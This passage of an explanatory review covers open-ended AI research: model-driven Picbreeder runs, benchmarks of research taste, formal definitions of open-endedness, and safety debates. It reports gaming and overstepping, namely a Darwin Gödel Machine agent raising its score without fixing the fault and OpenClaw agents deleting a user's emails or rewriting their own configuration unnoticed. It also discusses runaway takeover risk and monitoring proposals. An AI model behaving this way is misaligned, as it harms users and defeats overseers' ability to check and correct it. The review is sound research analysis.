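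Earle and colleagues replaced the users with vision-language models, mostly Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each session, the model started from scratch or from a published image, made choices over 20 generations, and published the result with a title. Each run had 2,000 sessions. In some runs, the researchers gave each session one of up to 1,000 short personality descriptions to imitate the variety of human users.

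The table compares the resulting archives. Object recall measures how closely the images match 1,824 everyday objects. Visual coverage measures how much the images differ in appearance, and semantic coverage measures how much their captions differ in meaning. Higher scores are better for all three.

| Who made the choices | Object recall | Visual coverage | Semantic coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human users | 0.089 | 0.681 | 0.730 |
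| Gemini 2.5 Pro, default | 0.087 | 0.614 | 0.696 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 1,000 personas | 0.088 | 0.665 | 0.734 |
| Random choice | 0.080 | 0.612 | 0.692 |

With the default settings, Gemini was almost as good as people at finding recognisable objects, but its archives were hardly more varied than those made by random choice. It kept choosing the same few images as starting points, and some archives contained dozens of near-copies of the same fox or fishbone. Making some of its choices random increased the variety, but Gemini still chose a small number of images more often than the rest.

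People also made bigger jumps than Gemini. One human lineage went from a face to an eye, then a frog, then a car, while Gemini reached a car through a car seat, a dashboard and a hood ornament. The human route fits Lehman and Stanley's argument that stepping stones seldom resemble what they lead to.

The 1,000 personas closed most of the gap in visual coverage and raised semantic coverage slightly above the human figure. But between 10% and 20% of the images in those archives were unrecognisable, noisy grey patterns, which hardly appeared in the other runs. Earle and colleagues think they may work like adversarial images, which cause a model to detect things that people don't see. As with ANNECS-OMNI, a model helped to grade what a model had chosen. Gemini 2.5 Pro also wrote the captions used for the semantic score, so noise could count as something new if the model described it in a new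 way.

The newer Gemini 3 Pro did worse than Gemini 2.5 Pro and focused even more on perfecting particular images. The researchers haven't yet asked people to compare the archives, so the claim that the human archive is better is based on their own impressions and these scores.

### Choosing experiments and choosing problems

Models do much better when someone else sets the goal. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) measured how well models design experiments on eight AI research problems, such as selecting training data. The model under test decided which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, while a separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, ran the experiments. Twenty-four experts worked under the same conditions, at least two on each problem, and the best human attempt on each problem served as the standard.

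Claude Opus 5.5 used computing time 2.3 times as efficiently as that standard (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). At that rate, it would need about 17 GPU-hours to match a result that took the best expert 40.

Every problem in TasteVal came with a score to improve, so the test doesn't measure the ability to pick problems worth solving, as Jaffe and Sherburn point out. Clear scores seem to have helped the models. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method for four of the problems from an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.0, its efficiency fell from 1.12 times the expert standard to 0.54, although four problems are too few to be sure. They also checked 540 of the models' final submissions for originality and found none with a major component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions had none either, so the tasks may not have required invention.

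*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) comes closer to testing the choice of goals. It asks models which of two proposals for AI safety research is better. Claude Fable 5, the best model tested, agreed with experienced researchers on 60% of 92 pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for other researchers. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so Fable 5 may have done little better than guessing. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, though they are among the strongest models on other tests.

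Baig and colleagues kept only the pairs of research proposals on which researchers had a strong preference after discussing them with a colleague. Before those discussions, the researchers agreed with each other only 53% of the time, so there may be no shared human judgment about many proposals for a model to learn.

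## 2019 to 2026: the dispute over open-ended AI as a route to general capability and a source of risk

The ability to choose good problems matters most to researchers who expect open-ended systems to lead to general AI. In 2019, Clune thought an AI-generating algorithm was "more likely" to produce general AI first than the manual path, in which people build it piece by piece, though with "high uncertainty". An algorithm that generates its own training can use as much computing power as anyone gives it, and a small team can start work on one immediately. The manual path ends with assembling the pieces, a job Clune compared to the Apollo programme. Clune conceded that the computing power an AI-generating algorithm needs might arrive too late, and expected the manual path to produce more useful systems in the near to middle term.

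The forecast is hard to judge. People designed the architecture and training procedure of today's large language models and collected the text, which suggests the manual path. But the method has few parts and improves with computing power, which is how Clune expected an AI-generating algorithm to succeed. Clune also wrote that the AI-generating approach would be validated if a few simple building blocks proved to be enough, so success with almost any simple method could count in its favour.

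Clune argued that even a 1% to 5% chance of the approach reaching general AI first would justify a matching share of research money, provided that the benefits of getting there sooner outweigh the risks.

Clune considered those risks greater than on the manual path. The aim is to start a runaway process, and the right combination of parts might set it off without warning. A scientist could start an experiment and find the next morning that it had worked, although Clune thought this unlikely to happen soon. The resulting AI might also have bad values. A simulated world built on ruthless competition could breed deception and violence because they help agents survive, and if such worlds gave faster results, some groups would be tempted to use them. People would probably understand the resulting AI less well than a machine they had assembled themselves. Evolution also caused vast animal suffering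 on the way to human intelligence, and a simulated version might make its agents suffer too. Clune published the proposal anyway, reasoning that if this is the fastest route, somebody will take it, and society should know the risks in advance.

### A formal definition

Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, gave open-endedness a formal definition. It involves a system that produces a sequence of artifacts, such as inventions, papers or trained agents, and an observer who tries to predict later artifacts from earlier ones. Let ℓ(t, T) be the observer's error in predicting artifact T after seeing the first t artifacts, and let E stand for the average over chance. The system is open-ended for that observer if it meets two conditions:

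Novelty: for every t and every T > t, there is a later T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)]

Learnability: for every t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)]

Novelty means that whenever the observer stops learning, something later in the sequence will be harder to predict. Learnability means that seeing more of the sequence always improves the observer's predictions. Suppose a student has read a laboratory's first ten papers and tries to guess what later ones will contain. The student's error might be 4 for the 20th paper and 6 for the 30th, which illustrates novelty. If reading five more papers cuts the error for the 20th to 3, that illustrates learnability.

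A television showing static fails the test. The observer soon learns that the pixels are random, and after that, new frames are no harder to predict than earlier ones. If someone keeps switching the television to unrelated channels, each switch may surprise the observer, but seeing the earlier channels does not help the observer predict the next.

Whether a system counts as open-ended depends on who is observing it and for how long. A mouse learns nothing from a series of new aircraft designs, an engineering student learns a lot, and an alien with far more advanced knowledge might find none of them new. AdA, a Google DeepMind agent trained in a three-dimensional world with 25 billion possible task variants, kept surprising people with its abilities for about a month of training before the novelty began to level off.

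Hughes and colleagues' definition of open-endedness is good at excluding noise, but it doesn't determine which discoveries are worth having. It counts as interesting whichever features the observer chooses to predict, so a student who ignores a paper's font gives it no weight in the error measure. Somebody still has to choose those features, just as somebody had to choose the distance function in novelty search. An observer who cared about the position of every fork could find a series of ever more elaborate silverware arrangements open-ended. The novelty condition also sets no minimum, so artifacts could become harder to predict by smaller and smaller amounts forever and still qualify.

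### Must superhuman AI be open-ended?

Hughes and colleagues use "superhuman AI" to mean a system that does a wide range of tasks better than any human. People keep adding to knowledge by proposing ideas, testing them and building on the ones that survive. A system that couldn't do this would fall short of people in an important respect, so Hughes and colleagues conclude that superhuman AI must be open-ended.

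Hughes and colleagues doubt that training on ever larger datasets will produce this ability. A model trained on fixed data can't keep surprising an observer who has learned the same data. In principle a dataset could teach a model how to make discoveries, but people seldom record in full how they invent things, and a discoverer has to keep adapting to its own earlier findings. They therefore recommend combining foundation models with open-ended algorithms. The algorithm would gather new experience, while the model would act as a "proxy observer" that steers the search towards what people would find new and interesting. They cite OMNI and OMNI-EPIC as early evidence that this may work.

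Training for open-ended discovery may not be a practical way to build superhuman AI, even if such AI must be able to keep making discoveries. The ability might emerge late in systems trained mainly for other purposes. Hughes and colleagues allow for this, since they consider it unlikely rather than impossible that people could efficiently collect a suitable dataset in advance.

Their own examples show that an open-ended system can be narrow. AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players, kept finding strategies that surprised experts and taught them something, but it could only play Go. General ability may not require open-endedness. Clune pointed out that an AI-generating algorithm aimed only at passing the Turing test, in which a machine must convince people in conversation that it is human, would stop once it had produced general AI.

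The definition also creates a problem for the claim about superhuman AI. An average Go player eventually stops learning from AlphaZero, AlphaGo's successor, because its play becomes too unusual to follow, so AlphaZero is no longer open-ended for that player. A superhuman AI could become too hard for anyone to follow, and it would then not be open-ended for any human observer. Hughes and colleagues respond that people should build systems that help human observers keep up.

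Their plan also needs a proxy observer with good judgment. So far the evidence that models can fill this role is mixed. Models' ratings of how interesting existing maths problems are matched people's ratings well, but in the Picbreeder experiment, Gemini's default choices produced hardly more variety than random ones.

### Where general capability has come from

The main argument against open-endedness as a route to general AI is that other methods have produced the general ability of today's models. Hughes and colleagues themselves attributed the surge in general capability up to 2024 mainly to training foundation models on internet-scale data, but predicted that gains from scaling this training alone would soon plateau. Developers have since added a great deal of reinforcement learning, in which models gain new experience by attempting problems. This supports the view that passively collected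 data isn't enough. But developers set the goals, such as reaching the right answer to a maths question or writing a program that passes its tests, so the models became more capable without having to decide what was worth learning.

Proving a famous conjecture takes great capability, including good judgment about which ideas to pursue. But people have already decided that the conjecture is worth proving, so a proof doesn't show whether a machine can choose questions well.

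*Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025, presented at ICLR 2026), by Jenny Zhang, Shengran Hu and colleagues, including Clune, combines open-ended search with a goal that people set. The system keeps an archive of coding agents, which are programs that let a language model read, edit and run code. It picks an agent, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent uses a record of its failures to rewrite its own code, for example by adding a better editing tool. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive, even with a low score, because a weak agent may lead to a strong one.

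The best agent's success rate rose from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. Versions without the open-ended archive or without self-modification did worse. The researchers also reported that an agent sometimes improved its score without fixing the underlying fault.

These results are good evidence that keeping stepping stones helps in designing agents. They are weaker evidence about the route to general AI, because people chose the benchmarks and the language model inside the agents never changed. In May 2025, the month the paper appeared, Anthropic reported that its new model, Claude Sonnet 4, scored 72.7% on SWE-bench Verified, a checked version of the benchmark. The scores aren't strictly comparable, but training a better model was evidently a strong alternative to searching for a better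 agent.

Clune and Stanley, who co-wrote OMNI, now work on open-endedness in industry. Clune's company, Recursive Superintelligence, says it is building AI that improves itself. Stanley leads work on open-endedness at Lila Sciences, which says it is building "scientific superintelligence" by connecting AI to automated laboratories. Such ambitions have become common. In September 2026, Fortune's *As AI companies get closer to 'recursive self-improvement'* (2026) described models that teach themselves as an ever closer prospect, and quoted a physics professor who called full autonomy "the worst idea in the history of humanity".

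### Creativity against control

Before these companies existed, Ecoffet, Clune and Lehman (2020) made the case for caution in *Open Questions in Creating Safe Open-ended AI*. They argued that open-ended systems are risky because people control them only indirectly. What the designer wants may differ from what the search rewards, which may differ from what the resulting agents want. Evolution, for example, rewards survival and reproduction, and happened to produce human intelligence. Humans want food and sex for their own sake, so they overeat and use birth control. In ordinary machine learning, a designer who wants an accurate classifier can reward accuracy. The designer of an open-ended system is more like the regulator of an economy, who sets incentives without knowing what people will invent.

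Tighter control of an open-ended AI system might remove the reason for building it. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine one society in which scientists study whatever they like and share everything, and another in which a central agency assigns topics and restricts what scientists tell each other. The first would probably make more discoveries, including some dangerous ones, while the second might make very few.

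Ecoffet and colleagues also argue that much of what people value, such as justice and creativity, exists because humans moved beyond evolution's incentives. Much safety research tries to prevent an AI from departing from its objective in this way, but some departures may be desirable. Human attempts to steer evolution have had mixed results. Breeders produced tame foxes in 30 generations, but the cane toads released in Australia damaged the ecosystem and did nothing about the problem they were meant to solve. Ecoffet and colleagues offer "few confident recommendations".

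Sheth, Wehner and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Safety Must Precede the Deployment of Open-Ended AI Agents*, apply similar concerns to agents built on language models. They adopt the definition from Hughes and colleagues and point out that its novelty condition guarantees unpredictability. Whatever an observer knows today, some later artifact will be harder to foresee, so a safety check can expire. To express this, they let h(A) be the harm that an artifact A causes and Mₜ be what the observer knows at time t. The estimated risk is then:

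Rₜ(A) = E[h(A) | Mₜ]

A safety check expires if an artifact from time t′ is within the acceptable limit ε but one from a later time t* is not:

Rₜ(A at t′) ≤ ε and Rₜ(A at t*) > ε, for some t < t′ < t*

They describe drifting alignment in the same way, replacing harm with a measure of how badly an artifact fits human values.

The formulas define these failures but don't show that they will occur. A system that composed ever stranger music could satisfy the novelty condition without hurting anyone. Sheth and colleagues acknowledge that drifting alignment doesn't follow from novelty and learnability alone. The formula for an expired check also uses the observer's knowledge at time t to estimate both risks, so it misses the worst case, in which the observer badly underestimates a later danger.

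Sheth and colleagues cite as evidence reported incidents involving OpenClaw, an AI agent that can act on a user's accounts and files. One OpenClaw agent began deleting a user's emails after its working memory filled up and it lost an instruction to ask for confirmation. Another scheduled a nightly job that added new instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the change in its behaviour for two weeks. These cases show that an agent can lose or rewrite the rules meant to guide it. Sheth and colleagues present them as precursors because fully open-ended agents are not yet widely used.

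Experiments have demonstrated a narrower set of problems. Agents exploit badly chosen measures, as they did in the digital evolution anecdotes and in the Darwin Gödel Machine. In OMNI-EPIC, success checks written by a model often failed to match human judgements, and DéjàQ's learnability score favoured invalid maths problems. So far, such failures have mostly spoiled results in simulations and benchmarks. The risks of a sudden takeoff, values shaped by competition, drifting alignment in a fully open-ended system and suffering agents are still supported by argument rather than experiment. The lack of experimental evidence is a poor reason to dismiss them, because an experiment that set off a runaway process would come too late to serve as a warning.

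### Proposed remedies

Some safer experiments could replace part of the argument with measurements. Ecoffet and colleagues suggest running an open-ended search for a while, copying it, and continuing the copies with different random numbers. If the copies end up in similar places, designers have some hope of predicting where a search will go. Another proposed test requires a search to find as many new robot behaviours as possible without ever trying one that makes the robot hit a wall. This is harder than learning to avoid walls after a few collisions, but closer to what safety would require where a single mistake does serious harm.

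Sheth and colleagues recommend lightweight monitors that screen every artifact and pass doubtful ones to more careful reviewers. They would also limit how much complexity can increase from one artifact to the next, and repeat safety tests throughout a system's life. They argue that speed, novelty and safety conflict, so improving any two must worsen the third. They don't demonstrate this, and a better monitor might catch more dangers without slowing the search or making it less creative. Open-ended methods can also help with safety, since researchers already use them to find inputs that make models misbehave. Sheth and colleagues accept this but reply that the same methods can produce failures that are harder to predict.

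In OMNI, Zhang and colleagues expect any model of interestingness to develop faults once an algorithm optimises against it, for the same reason that earlier formulas failed. They propose improving the model through Open-Endedness with Human Feedback. People would evaluate a foundation model's judgments of interest, and developers would train the model further on their answers, as often as necessary. Developers already use a similar method to train chatbots. In an appendix on safety, Zhang and colleagues suggest that feedback from people could help keep the system in line with human values, and that feedback from another AI could make it less likely to select dangerous tasks.

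The OMNI paper doesn't test either kind of feedback. Its closest experiment is the one with synonyms, in which the researchers corrected the model's mistake by changing the prompt. In a preliminary trial, GPT-3 and GPT-4 also revised their labels after analysing the agent's success rates, without a person pointing out the mistake.

Two other studies, both from 2023, tested related ideas. *Quality Diversity through Human Feedback*, by Li Ding, Jenny Zhang and colleagues, used people's judgments of similarity to learn which outputs count as different. *Quality-Diversity through AI Feedback*, by Herbie Bradley and colleagues, used language models to judge the quality and variety of creative writing. Both studies aimed to produce better and more varied results, not to keep dangerous tasks out.

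Using OMNI's filter for safety would require the model to judge harm separately, because even with better feedback about interest it could rate a dangerous task as very interesting. OMNI also only reduces the weight of a rejected task to a thousandth of its previous value, so the agent may still practise it occasionally. This is harmless when the task is collecting a second piece of wood, but a dangerous task would need a weight of zero.
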